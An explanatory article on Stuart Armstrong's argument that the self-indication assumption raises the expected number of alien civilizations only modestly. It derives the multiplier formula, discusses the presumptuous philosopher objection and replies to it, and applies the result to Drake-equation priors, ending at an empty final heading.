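# Stuart Armstrong's argument that the self-indication assumption can raise the expected population only slightly

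## The self-indication assumption and the formula for the expected population

The self-indication assumption (SIA) is a rule for drawing conclusions from the fact that one exists. It shifts belief toward hypotheses on which there are more observers in one's own situation. It belongs to anthropic reasoning, the part of probability theory and philosophy that deals with evidence people can have only because they exist. SIA usually raises estimates of how common other civilizations are. The mathematician Stuart Armstrong showed that under many priors, the expected number of civilizations rises by a factor of between 2 and 100. Many people expect an enormous increase, largely because of a thought experiment about a "presumptuous philosopher" who uses SIA to declare one cosmological theory a trillion times more likely than its rival.

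A prior is the set of probabilities someone gives to competing hypotheses before considering a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the set they hold afterwards. The expected value of a quantity is its average over the hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. It can be far from any likely value. For example, a 1% chance of a million civilizations and a 99% chance of none gives an expected value of 10,000 civilizations.

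### SIA and its rival

Armstrong (2021), in *Anthropics*, gives a case in which the two main rules of anthropic reasoning disagree. A godlike machine builds a tunnel and flips a fair coin. On heads it creates one person in the tunnel, and on tails it creates 99. You wake up in the tunnel, knowing all this, and the two rules give different probabilities that the coin landed heads.

Under SIA, you weight each outcome by the number of people it puts in your situation. The coin is fair, and heads puts 1 person in the tunnel while tails puts 99, so the probability of heads is 1%. Under the rival self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from the observers who actually exist in some chosen "reference class". If that class is everyone in the tunnel, all its members wake up there whichever way the coin fell, so waking there is no evidence about the coin and the probability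 of heads stays at 1/2.

Joe Carlsmith, who defends SIA in *Learning from the fact that you exist*, compares the two assumptions with a formula. Let n be the number of people in your situation in a given world, and r the number of people in your reference class there. SIA multiplies the prior probability of that world by n, and SSA multiplies it by n/r. The SSA answer therefore depends on the choice of reference class. If the class also includes ten people who live outside the tunnel, the probability of heads under SSA drops from 50% to about 9%, and with a vast number of outsiders it approaches 1%, which is the SIA answer in every case.

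The philosopher Nick Bostrom named SIA, and in *Anthropic Bias* (2002) he stated it as a preference, other things equal, for hypotheses with many observers over hypotheses with few. He also rejected it. In *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković specified that SIA boosts a hypothesis in proportion to its number of observers, and asked why merely existing, without any empirical finding, should lead anyone to favor populous worlds.

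Much of the dispute depends on whether you could have failed to exist. The physicist Ken Olum, who defends SIA, illustrates this with two experiments on a large pool of volunteers. In one, the experimenter flips a coin and picks ten people at random if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Anyone picked should favor tails by 100 to 1. In the other, the experimenter guarantees you a place however the coin lands, so getting in is no evidence about the coin. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, argues that coming into existence resembles the random draw. A guarantee can cover at most ten people, since heads has only ten places, but everyone who wakes up in such a case has the same information and should be able to reason the same way.

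Olum also points to a strange jump under SSA. If the tails population is fixed at ten billion and the heads population shrinks, the SSA probability of heads stays at 1/2 as long as at least one person remains, then drops to zero when nobody does. Under SIA, it falls smoothly to zero. These arguments don't settle whether to use SIA, but Armstrong's result doesn't depend on that, because he shows only how much your expected population changes if you do.

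### Existence as ordinary evidence

Armstrong's own case for SIA is that it hardly counts as a special rule. Armstrong (2021), in *SIA is basically just Bayesian updating on existence*, argues that if the universe contains no exact duplicates of you, SIA is the same update an outside observer would make on hearing that you exist. If theory Tᵢ has prior probability pᵢ and gives you a probability qᵢ of existing, then

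P(Tᵢ | you exist) = pᵢqᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼqⱼ.

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities on evidence. The proof uses the fact that SIA gives the same answer for any reference class that includes everyone subjectively indistinguishable from you. We can therefore shrink the class until it holds only exact copies of you. If a universe can contain at most one such copy, the expected number of copies equals the probability that you exist, so weighting by either gives the same result.

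The condition about duplicates is less restrictive than it looks. Suppose N exact copies of you are each about to make a series of independent random observations. Once the number of observations is well above log₂N, any given copy has almost certainly seen a sequence that no other copy has. For a trillion copies, this would take rather more than 40 coin flips. Updating on those future observations then recovers SIA.

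*Non-poisonous cake*, the next post in Armstrong's series, extends the idea to a case of survival. A coin is equally likely to be fair, biased toward heads or biased toward tails. You eat a cake, look at the coin, see tails, and shift your belief toward the tails-biased coin. Then you learn that the cake would have been poisoned if the coin had landed heads. Armstrong argues that the update stays the same, even though you could only ever have seen tails. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026), a paper on life in the universe, likewise defines SIA in terms of individual existence, so that a person's existence supports the hypotheses that make that particular person's existence more likely.

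On this reading, SIA favors theories that make your existence likely, not theories with many observers as such. It raises the expected number of other observers only to the extent that their existence and yours have a common cause. A theory on which life arises easily makes humans more probable, so SIA favors it, and the theory also predicts many aliens. SIA does not favor a theory that some exotic chemistry fills the gas giants with thinking beings if that theory leaves the chance of humans unchanged. Armstrong therefore considers the slogan "SIA implies there are a lot of observers" an error.

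These posts belong to a series called *Practical Guide to Anthropics*. For ordinary cases, Armstrong advises readers to forget the definition of SIA and do a conventional Bayesian update on their own existence, adding that this might not raise their expected population by much. He argues for this in *The SIA population update can be surprisingly small*, which GreaterWrong, a front end to the forum LessWrong, lists under 8 July 2021. He claims that with many reasonable priors the update at most doubles the expected population, and that the one set of published estimates he had available gives a factor of about seven for civilizations per planet.

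### Deriving the multiplier

Let ρ be the probability that a given planet produces an advanced civilization. Across many planets, ρ is also roughly the fraction that produce one, so it can be called a density. Nobody knows ρ, so the argument starts with a prior distribution f(ρ) over the numbers from 0 to 1, with mean μ and variance σ² (the average squared distance from the mean). Before any evidence, μ is the probability of finding a civilization on the next planet you visit. Armstrong sets aside civilizations that spread from planet to planet, simulated observers, and Boltzmann brains (observers that form by random fluctuation).

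The evidence is that this planet has a civilization. For a given ρ, the probability of that evidence is just ρ. Bayes' theorem therefore multiplies the prior by ρ and rescales so that the total comes to 1. The rescaling constant is the average of ρ under the prior, which is μ:

f′(ρ) = ρf(ρ) / μ.

To get the new mean μ′, multiply by ρ once more and integrate:

μ′ = ∫ρ²f(ρ)dρ / μ = E[ρ²] / E[ρ].

Since the variance equals E[ρ²] − μ², the numerator is σ² + μ². Dividing the new mean by the old one gives the multiplier:

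M = μ′/μ = 1 + σ²/μ².

For a fixed number of planets, the expected number of civilizations on the other planets grows by the same factor M.

Updating on our existence multiplies the expected density by a factor M, which depends only on the ratio of the prior's standard deviation σ to its mean. M is 2 if σ equals the mean and 101 if σ is ten times the mean. For M to reach a million, σ has to be about a thousand times the mean, which can only happen when nearly all of the mean comes from a small chance that the density ρ is vastly higher than usual.

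The algebra works for head counts too. In the comments on the post, a reader imagined copies of themselves in four boxes, with 1, 10, 100 and 1000 copies, and a prior of 1/4 on being in each box. The update takes the fullest box from 25% to about 90%. The reader asked whether this increase, about 3.5 times, was the small update Armstrong had in mind. It wasn't. Armstrong treated the boxes as four possible populations and computed the expected population, which is 1111/4, or about 278, before the update. Afterwards the probabilities are 1/1111, 10/1111, 100/1111 and 1000/1111, and the expectation is

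(1² + 10² + 100² + 1000²) / 1111 ≈ 909,

an increase of 3.27 times.

In this example, the expected population and the probability of the largest population rise by similar factors only by accident. Armstrong's follow-up example has possible populations of 1, 1000 and 10¹², with prior odds of 1 : 1 : 10⁻³⁶. The expected population doubles from about 500 to about 1000, while the probability of the largest population rises by a factor of about two billion. Armstrong's reply gives this factor as 10²¹, which is an arithmetical slip. Even after this increase, the probability is only about 10⁻²⁷, far too low for a population of a trillion to noticeably affect the expected population.

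### What different priors give

The multiplier M can be at most 1/μ, because a density can't be more than 1 and so neither can the mean after the update. If the prior mean is one in a thousand, for example, the update can raise it at most a thousandfold. If the hypotheses differ in the total size of the universe, the formula still holds with population in place of ρ, but the limit becomes the largest population the prior allows divided by the prior mean population.

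A low mean raises the ceiling on M but does not by itself make M large. If every value of ρ in a prior is multiplied by a tiny ε, the mean is multiplied by ε and the variance by ε², so σ²/μ² and M don't change. For example, if you are sure that ρ lies between 0 and one in a billion, and consider every value in between equally likely, the prior probability of a civilization on your own planet is one in two billion. The update still raises your expected density by only a third.

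| Prior for ρ | Multiplier M | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate (ρ known exactly) | 1 | any value of ρ |
| Uniform from 0 to 1, or to any lower limit | 4/3 | mean rises from 1/2 to 2/3 |
| Beta with α = 1 | below 2 | β = 10: mean rises from 1/11 to 1/6 |
| Beta with α = 1/n | below n + 1 | α = 1/4: below 5 |
| Log-normal, far below the cap at 1 | e to the variance of ln ρ | about 200 for a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, about 1.6 billion for two |
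| All-or-nothing (ρ is 0 or 1) | 1/μ | mean of one in a million: M is a million |

The beta distributions are a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1, with density proportional to ρ^(α−1)(1−ρ)^(β−1) and mean α/(α+β). They suit this problem because they are easy to update on evidence. A planet with a civilization adds 1 to α, and a dead planet adds 1 to β. Our own existence therefore raises the mean from α/(α+β) to (α+1)/(α+β+1), which multiplies it by less than (α+1)/α. This limit doesn't depend on β, so it holds no matter how many dead planets astronomers have counted. With α = 1, the mean less than doubles even if β is a billion.

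M gets large in this family only when α is close to zero, which concentrates the probability near ρ = 0 and leaves a thin tail toward 1. Armstrong sees no clear reason to pick an α like 10⁻²⁰. He concedes that the log-normal prior, under which the logarithm of ρ follows a bell curve, is a more serious problem for the claim that updates are small. Multiplying many independent uncertain factors together gives approximately this distribution. It also roughly fits the beliefs of someone who thinks life needs some number of improbable steps but is unsure how many. A standard deviation of two orders of magnitude is modest for such a question, yet the formula then gives an M of about 1.6 billion.

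That figure depends heavily on the tail of the bell curve. The mean after the update gets most of its value from densities around 18 orders of magnitude above the median, more than nine standard deviations out. Unless the median is well below 10⁻¹⁸, those densities would be greater than 1, which is impossible. With a median of 10⁻¹⁰ and the curve cut off at 1, M is about 48,000. This is still a huge update, so some plausible priors do have very large multipliers. But a billionfold increase requires an extremely low median and confidence in the exact shape of the prior's far tail, where there is little reason for confidence.

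A very wide prior can also have a moderate M. One example, not in Armstrong's post, is a log-uniform prior from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1, which gives equal probability to each order of magnitude. If L is the natural logarithm of 10¹⁰⁰, about 230, then the mean of ρ is almost exactly 1/L, or 0.0043, and the mean of ρ² is 1/(2L). Dividing the mean of ρ² by the square of the mean of ρ gives M = L/2, or about 115.

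The median behaves quite differently. Before the update it is 10⁻⁵⁰: you think it as likely as not that civilizations are too rare for there to be another anywhere in the observable universe. Multiplying the log-uniform density by ρ leaves a flat distribution from practically 0 to 1, so afterwards the median is about 1/2. It has gone up by a factor of 5 × 10⁴⁹ while the mean has gone up by 115. (Under the log-normal prior, away from the cap, mean and median rise by the same factor.)

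The mean moves so little because most of it already came from the top of the range. Densities between 0.1 and 1 supply 90% of the prior mean, despite having only 1% of the prior probability. Since the update multiplies the probability of each value of ρ by ρ/μ, each part of the range gets a probability equal to its former share of the mean. The chance that more than a tenth of all planets produce a civilization therefore rises from 1% to 90%.

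## The presumptuous philosopher objection

In Bostrom's thought experiment, it is the year 2100 and physicists have only two candidate theories of everything left, T1 and T2. Both describe a finite universe, but T1 implies a trillion trillion observers (10²⁴) and T2 a trillion times as many (10³⁶). Theoretical considerations favor neither, and the physicists are about to run a simple experiment that will rule one of them out. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them the experiment is unnecessary, because T2 has a trillion times as many observers and is therefore already about a trillion times more likely.

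As an argument against SIA, this comes to:

1. If SIA is right, the philosopher should be almost certain of T2 before anyone runs the experiment.
2. It is unreasonable to be that certain without the experiment.
3. So SIA is wrong.

Bostrom and Ćirković regard the case as close to a reductio ad absurdum. The first premise is mostly arithmetic, but Carlsmith (2022) explains in *A Stranger Priority?* that it requires the extra observers to be people you might be, for all you know. If both theories put Earth at the center of a finite sphere of space, and T2 only adds observers who can tell that they are somewhere else, SIA gives T2 no advantage. In Bostrom's case nobody knows their place in the cosmos, so the first premise holds and the dispute is about the second.

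### The multiplier in the philosopher's case

Armstrong restates the case in terms of density. Under T1, one planet in a trillion produces a civilization (ρ = 10⁻¹²), and under T2 every planet does (ρ = 1). If the two theories start out equally likely, the expected density is about 1/2. SIA multiplies the probability of each theory by its ρ, which makes T2 a trillion times more likely than T1. This raises the expected density to almost exactly 1, so M, the factor by which it increases, is only about 2.

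Whatever the starting odds, the update shifts them toward T2 by the same factor of a trillion. M varies enormously:

| Odds T1 : T2 before | Odds T1 : T2 after | Expected density before | Expected density after | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 10¹² | 1 : 10²⁴ | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| 1 : 1 | 1 : 10¹² | about 1/2 | about 1 | about 2 |
| 10⁶ : 1 | 1 : 10⁶ | about 10⁻⁶ | about 1 | about a million |
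| 10¹² : 1 | 1 : 1 | about 2 × 10⁻¹² | about 1/2 | about 2.5 × 10¹¹ |
| 10²⁴ : 1 | 10¹² : 1 | about 10⁻¹² | about 2 × 10⁻¹² | about 2 |

Armstrong's post gives an M of half a trillion for odds of a trillion to one against T2. This is twice the figure in the table because Armstrong rounds the prior mean to 10⁻¹². T1 and T2 each contribute about that much, so the mean is 2 × 10⁻¹².

If T2 has a prior probability p well above one in a trillion, the expected density is about p before the update and about 1 after it, so M is roughly 1/p. M is therefore small if T2 was already plausible and large if the evidence was against it. M falls again only when T2 is so improbable that a trillionfold boost still leaves its probability negligible, as in the last row.

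The objection is strongest when the evidence opposes T2. If the odds are a million to one against T2, the physicists have excellent grounds for rejecting it, yet the philosopher still ends up a million to one in its favor. The expected density also rises a millionfold, so the philosopher can't be defended here by appeal to a small multiplier.

Armstrong warns that the anthropic update can be very strong without changing the expected population much, and uses the even-odds case as his example. He doesn't offer this result as an answer to the objection. The first premise is about the probability of T2, which is the same however small M is, and the second is about how certain anyone should be without an experiment. Armstrong is correcting a separate belief, that SIA multiplies the number of aliens you should expect by millions. If you give even odds to a universe in which every planet is inhabited,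 you already expect a huge number of aliens before applying SIA.

### Combining theories

T1 and T2 each fix ρ exactly, so each has a multiplier M of 1 when taken alone. A prior that mixes them can have an M from 1 to about 2.5 × 10¹¹, depending on the odds it assigns them. All of the spread in the mixed prior comes from the difference between the two theories' values of ρ, which neither theory's multiplier reflects.

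The same thing can happen with vaguer theories. One school of biologists might think that ρ is between 0 and one in a billion, and another that it is between 0 and 1, with each school treating all values in its range as equally likely. Each school would update by a factor of 4/3. But if you give the second school a 1% chance of being right, your own M is about 133. So your update can be large even if every theory you take seriously has a small one.

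There is a limit in the other direction: the M of a mixture is never below the smallest M among its components. Let theory i have probability pᵢ, mean μᵢ and multiplier Mᵢ, and let m be the smallest of the Mᵢ. The mean of ρ² under theory i is Mᵢμᵢ², so

E[ρ²] = Σ pᵢMᵢμᵢ² ≥ m Σ pᵢμᵢ² ≥ m(Σ pᵢμᵢ)² = mμ².

Dividing by μ² gives M ≥ m. The second inequality holds because an average of squares is never less than the square of the average. (Armstrong proves the result at greater length in a footnote, where the inequality is printed the wrong way round.)

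### Total population instead of density

A commenter asked Armstrong whether the post had addressed a different problem, since Bostrom's T2 has a trillion times more observers in total, and that could be because the universe is bigger rather than more densely inhabited. Armstrong replied that the post used densities for consistency and that the argument also works for totals. He is right about totals. With Bostrom's numbers and even prior odds, the self-indication assumption again doubles the expected population, from about 5 × 10³⁵ to about 10³⁶.

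But M no longer has an upper limit of 1/μ, because a total population has no natural maximum. Suppose, for example, that the probability of exactly n civilizations is proportional to 1/n³. The expected number is then about 1.37. SIA multiplies each probability by n, so the new probabilities are proportional to 1/n². Their sum is finite, so they form a valid posterior, but its mean is infinite, and so is M.

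In this example, your beliefs about the competing hypotheses change little. The probability of a single civilization falls from 83% to 61%, and the probability of more than ten rises from 0.4% to about 6%. M is infinite only because of extremely large populations with tiny probabilities. If you rule out populations above a trillion, M drops to about 13, and with a limit of a trillion trillion it is only about 25.

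With a slightly heavier tail, SIA gives no answer. Suppose that there are 2 civilizations with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. SIA weights all these possibilities equally, and infinitely many equal probabilities can't add up to 1. The expected population is infinite even before the update, as it is under any broader prior that gives this hypothesis any probability. That is awkward for followers of Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of reasoning that gives some prior probability to every hypothesis a computer could simulate, including this one.

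Carlsmith thinks that the best version of SIA probably makes you certain that the universe contains infinitely many people in your situation. If so, you can't use SIA to compare infinite universes. Suppose God flips a coin and creates an infinite line of people. On heads, one person in every million wears a red jacket and the rest wear blue, and on tails everyone wears red. Finding that your jacket is red looks like strong evidence for tails, but both outcomes contain infinitely many people in red jackets, so SIA multiplies both by infinity. SSA fails too, because it needs the ratio of two infinite numbers. A natural fix is to count people per unit of space, but the answer can then depend on how they are arranged.

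### Replies to the objection

Olum accepts that the philosopher would be right if the two theories started out equally likely, but doubts that they should. If a stranger asks for a dollar and promises you ten tomorrow, you refuse, so you must think the chance of repayment is below 10%. If the stranger promises ten million dollars, you still refuse, so you must think the chance is below one in ten million. Olum suggests that the prior probability of a theory of the universe might likewise fall in proportion to the size of the universe it describes.

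With such a prior, T1 starts out a trillion times more likely than T2, and SIA makes them equally likely. The philosopher then agrees with the physicists that the experiment is worth running. But with this prior, SIA also multiplies the expected population by about 2.5 × 10¹¹.

Bostrom and Ćirković find no good reason for a penalty on size. Occam's razor is a rule against unnecessary assumptions, and nobody ordinarily uses it to argue that there are few electrons. Cosmologists show no preference for small universes, and many think the universe is infinite. The thought experiment also stipulates that theory supports T1 and T2 about equally, so Olum would have to show that such equal support is impossible.

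They then construct a sequel in which the penalty does not help. In 2200, the surviving theories, T3 and T4, agree about the size of the cosmos. Civilizations are a trillion times denser under T4, but under either theory they are so rare that we should expect none within our horizon. The philosopher, still alive thanks to life-extension research, accepts a bet that pays $1,000 if an experiment favors T4 and costs $10,000 if it favors T3. The experiment favors T3, so the philosopher loses. It had only a one-in-a-million chance of misleading, but the philosopher still gives T3 a probability of about one in a million and takes the same bet again. Olum could penalize theories for their number of observers instead of their size, but that would cancel SIA.

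Carlsmith makes the story harsher. The evidence already favors T1 by a thousand to one when the philosopher bets on T2 and loses. The evidence then favors T1 by a million to one, and the philosopher mortgages the house, bets on T2 again and loses again. Carlsmith grants that this is a very bad result for SIA. He thinks the story is a little unfair, because if SIA is right, the philosopher was almost certain to win, and losing twice is like watching someone you bet against win the lottery twice. He adds that nobody should be completely sure of SIA. Someone who gives SIA a 90% chance and SSA 10% might still give T1 about a 10% chance once the ordinary evidence strongly favors it. He doesn't think these points remove the difficulty.

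His main reply is that SSA leads to the same kind of overconfidence in other cases. If Earth is known to be at the center of the sphere, SSA strongly favors the smaller universe, because we make up a larger share of its observers. The same reasoning gives the doomsday argument. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that humanity will die out after 200 billion people have lived, and a 90% chance that it will last until there have been 200 trillion. Under SSA, with all humans as the reference class, learning that you are among the first 200 billion raises the probability of early extinction to about 99%.

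Carlsmith also argues that the presumptuous philosopher's reasoning is hard to separate from reasoning that many people accept. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters wake Beauty on Monday if a fair coin lands heads, and on both Monday and Tuesday if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between. The philosopher Cian Dorr imagined a version in which they wake her on both days either way, but if the coin landed heads, she hears a bell an hour after waking on Tuesday. Before the hour is up, Beauty should give each of the four possible awakenings a probability of 1/4. If the hour passes without a bell, she can rule out Tuesday after heads, which leaves a 1/3 chance of heads. It seems odd that her answer should be different if the experimenters never wake her on that Tuesday.

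If tails led to a trillion awakenings instead of two, the same reasoning would make Sleeping Beauty almost certain of tails. This is the philosopher's inference in a laboratory setting. Anyone who says 1/3 in the small case and rejects the philosopher's conclusion needs to explain what changes as the number grows. I think this is the best argument for tolerating the conclusion, though Carlsmith says only that we should be open to accepting it while we look for a better theory. He worries that someone could always invent a hypothesis with so many copies of you that its population outweighs its improbability.

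Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, defends SIA with less reluctance. Adelstein imagines a machine that will guarantee humanity an extremely long and populous future unless the next 100 hands of a certain poker game are all royal flushes. If SIA is false, Adelstein argues, you should expect the royal flushes, because being born this early in such a vast history would be even less likely. Under SIA, the larger population makes your existence more likely by the same factor that it makes your early birth less likely. The two effects cancel, so the royal flushes remain as improbable as in any other poker game.

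SIA can still make you confident that an extremely improbable hand was dealt a century ago, if that hand led to many more people existing. Adelstein accepts this and compares it to inferring that Caesar crossed the Rubicon from the traces it left. The comparison assumes that your existence is evidence in the same way as a Roman chronicle, which critics of SIA deny.

To support that assumption, Adelstein imagines a googolplex of eggs, each of which might become a person. On one hypothesis they all hatch, and on the other only a few million do. If you hatch, you have strong evidence for the first. This seems right to me, but the eggs supply a fixed list of candidates, each with a definite chance of hatching. Bostrom's physicists have no such list of possible people. Adelstein replies that it shouldn't matter whether each candidate got to think about the odds while still in its egg. But that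 doesn't show that there were any candidates when there are no eggs.

### Adding a selection step

Brendon Brewer, Geraint Lewis and Jesse Goodman propose a way to avoid the philosopher's conclusion while still counting existence as evidence. Their paper, *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, describes a reasoner named Alice who considers N sites where life could arise. Life appears at a given site with probability θ, and it leads to conscious observers with probability φ. If it does, there is a tiny probability ε that Alice, with all her particular memories, is there. The probability that she exists somewhere is about Nθφε.

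If Alice updates only on her own existence, she reaches drastic conclusions. If she starts with separate log-uniform priors on θ and φ that extend down to some very small value, her posterior for each is flat between roughly 0 and 1. She therefore becomes 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable sites.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman therefore add a second piece of data: Alice exists, and she is also the one selected from among all observers. If there are m observers in total, the probability that she exists is about εm and the probability of selecting her is 1/m. The product is ε for any m of at least one. Averaging over what might happen at the sites, the probability of Alice's data is

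ε[1 − (1 − θφ)ᴺ].

This is ε times the probability that any observers exist. It rises with θφ, then levels off once θφ is well above 1/N. Alice learns that the universe is hospitable enough to life that it would probably contain observers, but she learns very little else.

In Bostrom's original case, both theories guarantee observers, so the philosopher has no reason to prefer T2 and the physicists should run their experiment. In Armstrong's version, whether the philosopher has reason to prefer T2 depends on the number of planets. With far more than a trillion planets, both theories make observers practically certain and the odds stay the same. With only a million planets, T1 has about a one-in-a-million chance of producing any civilization, so the update still favors T2 by a million to one.

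The selection step is a form of SSA, as the three authors acknowledge, and it brings back the doomsday argument. The probability of the data, for someone who knows their place in the order of human births, is inversely proportional to the number of humans who will ever live. The authors accept this and call it a relatively modest factor that good information about the future can outweigh. The factor is modest when the choice is between billions and trillions of people, but in Adelstein's poker game it is so extreme that Alice should expect 100 royal flushes in a row.

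## The sevenfold estimate from the Drake equation

Armstrong's estimate that the self-indication assumption raises the expected number of civilizations sevenfold comes from a paper on the Fermi paradox. The paradox is that we expect the universe to be full of intelligent life but see no sign of any. The physicist Enrico Fermi raised it over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, when he asked his colleagues where everybody was. The Milky Way has hundreds of billions of stars, so even a small chance of a civilization around each one seems to imply that there are many.

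The usual tool for estimating how many is the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake reportedly jotted down to organize the agenda of a 1961 conference at Green Bank, according to *The Grass of the Universe* (2024). It estimates N, the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy, as a product of seven factors:

N = R\* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L.

Spahn and Teufl (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* that astronomers can observe only three of the Drake equation's seven factors. The equation can therefore give almost any value of N, depending on what you assume about the other four.

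### From single guesses to distributions

Most people who use the equation put in one best guess for each factor. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that this practice creates the paradox. In their toy example, the chance of a civilization arising at a star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. If you use the midpoint of 0.1 for all nine, the chance is one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the probability that it has none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If you instead draw each factor at random from its range, the expected number of civilizations is still 100, but the galaxy is empty 21% of the time.

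For the real equation, they use these distributions:

| Factor | Meaning | Distribution |
|---|---|---|
| R\* | stars formed in the galaxy per year | log-uniform, 1 to 100 |
| f_p | fraction of stars with planets | log-uniform, 0.1 to 1 |
| n_e | habitable planets per star with planets | log-uniform, 0.1 to 1 |
| f_l | fraction of habitable planets where life begins | 1 − e⁻ʳ, with r log-normal: median 1, standard deviation 50 orders of magnitude |
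| f_i | fraction of living planets that develop intelligence | log-uniform, 0.001 to 1 |
| f_c | fraction of intelligent civilizations that are detectable | log-uniform, 0.01 to 1 |
| L | years for which they stay detectable | log-uniform, 100 to 10 billion |

The unusual factor is f_l. The paper treats the origin of life as a chemical event that happens at some rate per unit of volume and time. Multiplying that rate by the volume of suitable material on a planet and by the time available gives r, the expected number of origins of life per planet. f_l is then the chance of at least one origin, 1 − e⁻ʳ. The time is uncertain by about three orders of magnitude and the volume by 20 or more. The rate is far more uncertain than either, since the first self-replicating molecules might have required an extremely unlikely combination of components.

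With these distributions, the mean of N is 27 million civilizations per galaxy, but the median is only 0.32. The probability that N is below 1, which Sandberg and colleagues treat as the chance that we are alone in the galaxy, is 52%. The probability that N is below 10⁻¹⁰, which would leave us alone in the observable universe, is 38%. Neither figure includes an update on the empty sky or an SIA update. Both come mostly from the uncertainty in f_l, since they are still 41% and 32% when every other factor is fixed at the most optimistic value in the literature.

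### Multiplying the multipliers

To apply SIA to these distributions, Armstrong first proves that the multipliers of independent factors multiply. Let X be the product of independent factors X₁, X₂, and so on. The mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means, and the same goes for their squares. So

M = E[X²] / E[X]² = ∏ E[Xᵢ²] / ∏ E[Xᵢ]² = ∏ Mᵢ.

In the toy example, each of the nine factors has a uniform prior starting at 0 and therefore an M of only 4/3, but together these multiply to (4/3)⁹, or about 13.

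The probability that a given planet produces a civilization is q × f_l × f_i, where q is the fraction of planets that can support life. For a log-uniform prior from a to b, the mean is (b − a)/ln(b/a) and the mean of the square is (b² − a²)/(2 ln(b/a)), which gives

M = (a + b) ln(b/a) / (2(b − a)).

For f_i, with a = 0.001 and b = 1, the multiplier M is about 3.5. Armstrong finds the multiplier for f_l by numerical integration. f_l has a mean of about 0.5 and a variance of about 0.25, so its M is about 2. He treats q as a constant, with an M of 1. Multiplying the three values gives about 7.

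For civilizations per star, f_p and n_e replace q. Each has an M of about 1.4, which brings the total to 14. The estimate for civilizations per galaxy also includes R\*, whose M of about 2.3 raises the total to 32. The figures rise because your existence is evidence that habitable planets are common as well as evidence that they tend to produce civilizations.

Armstrong leaves out f_c and L, which describe what happens to a civilization after it arises. *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a reason for treating such factors separately: the chance that a civilization like ours comes into being is roughly the same whatever becomes of it later. If f_c and L stay as they were, the mean of N rises by the same factor of 32, from 27 million to nearly 900 million. (Armstrong doesn't give this number.)

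The post also defends an assumption in Armstrong's calculation. SIA favors hypotheses that make your own existence likely, while f_l and f_i measure how often life and intelligence arise in general. But before you take your existence into account, you have no reason to think that the human route to civilization is unlike the average route. So if civilizations are ten times as likely to arise under one hypothesis as under another, you should expect humans to be ten times as likely too.

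A commenter objected that q should also have an M above 1. The commenter argued that all the factors are constants and have a variance only because nobody knows their values, which is true of q too. This is right, although the commenter didn't expect it to change the conclusion by much. Strictly speaking, 7 is the multiplier per *habitable* planet. If q is log-uniform over one order of magnitude, for instance, the multiplier per planet is about 10, and over two orders of magnitude it is 16.

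### Why the answer is only seven

M is only 2, even though the uncertainty about f_l covers hundreds of orders of magnitude, because f_l can't be greater than 1. Ten origins of life per planet and a trillion both make f_l practically 1. The software company Lumina observes in *Where is everybody?*, its reconstruction of the model, that the distribution has one spike near 0 and another near 1, with very little in between. This is almost an all-or-nothing prior with a mean of 1/2, which has an M of 2.

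The mean of f_i is about 14%, so before the update you already expect about 7% of habitable planets to produce a civilization. M can't exceed 1 divided by the prior mean, so here it is at most about 14. The update raises the expected density from 7% to about 50%. It nearly eliminates the half of the prior in which life is rare, and it turns the log-uniform distribution of f_i into a flat one.

The width of the distribution for r has little effect on M. Lumina gives r a standard deviation of 50 in natural logarithms, or about 22 orders of magnitude, yet f_l still has an M of about 2. M depends mainly on how much of the probability for f_l is near 1, which depends on the center of the distribution for r.

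Sandberg and colleagues had no scientific basis for choosing the center of the distribution. They set the median at one origin of life per planet because a high median works against their own conclusion that we could easily be alone. In a blog post also called *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg notes that the distribution makes life nearly universal half of the time. It even includes the possibility that life starts in any puddle of primordial soup left alone for a few minutes, which he doubts anybody believes.

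For Armstrong's purposes, the same choice is a generous one. A high median means a high prior mean, which leaves little room for an increase. *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* has the opposite aim, to show that SIA makes life common, and so it puts the median at a very pessimistic 10⁻¹⁰⁰ origins per planet. None of these sources calculates M for other medians, but the product rule makes it easy. Only the first row below matches Armstrong's calculation:

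| Median origins of life per habitable planet | Expected density before | Expected density after | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 50% | 7 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.3% | 49% | about 150 |
| 10⁻²⁰⁰ | 0.0005% | 49% | about 100,000 |

The expected density ends up at about 50% in every row. M is larger in the lower rows only because those priors are more pessimistic. The last row also depends on the doubtful far tail of the bell curve, more than four standard deviations above the median.

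Less extreme changes to f_l also affect the estimate. Lumina found a second version of f_l in the paper, which gives the rate, volume and time separate log-uniform distributions. That version puts only 16% of the probability near 1, which would raise the total multiplier from 7 to about 22. Lumina considered both of the paper's versions too extreme, so it also tried a beta distribution with α = 1 and β = 10, which would give a total of about 6.

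The range for f_i is another simplification. Sandberg thinks that the real uncertainty about f_i might also span 100 orders of magnitude, and says the paper used 0.001 to 1 because a wider range would have made many of the graphs hard to read. He mentions two alternatives. One is to model f_i in the same way as f_l, which, with the same center and width, would *lower* the total multiplier to about 4. The other is a very broad log-uniform distribution. If it ran from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1, the total would be about 230. (These multipliers, like Lumina's above, are not in the sources.)

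The sevenfold estimate follows from the paper's distributions, but it is weak evidence that the multiplier is small in general, because it assumes an even chance that life starts on most habitable planets. Someone who thinks life is probably rare should expect a larger multiplier, quite possibly above the range of 2 to 100 that Armstrong suggests is typical.

### The chance of being alone

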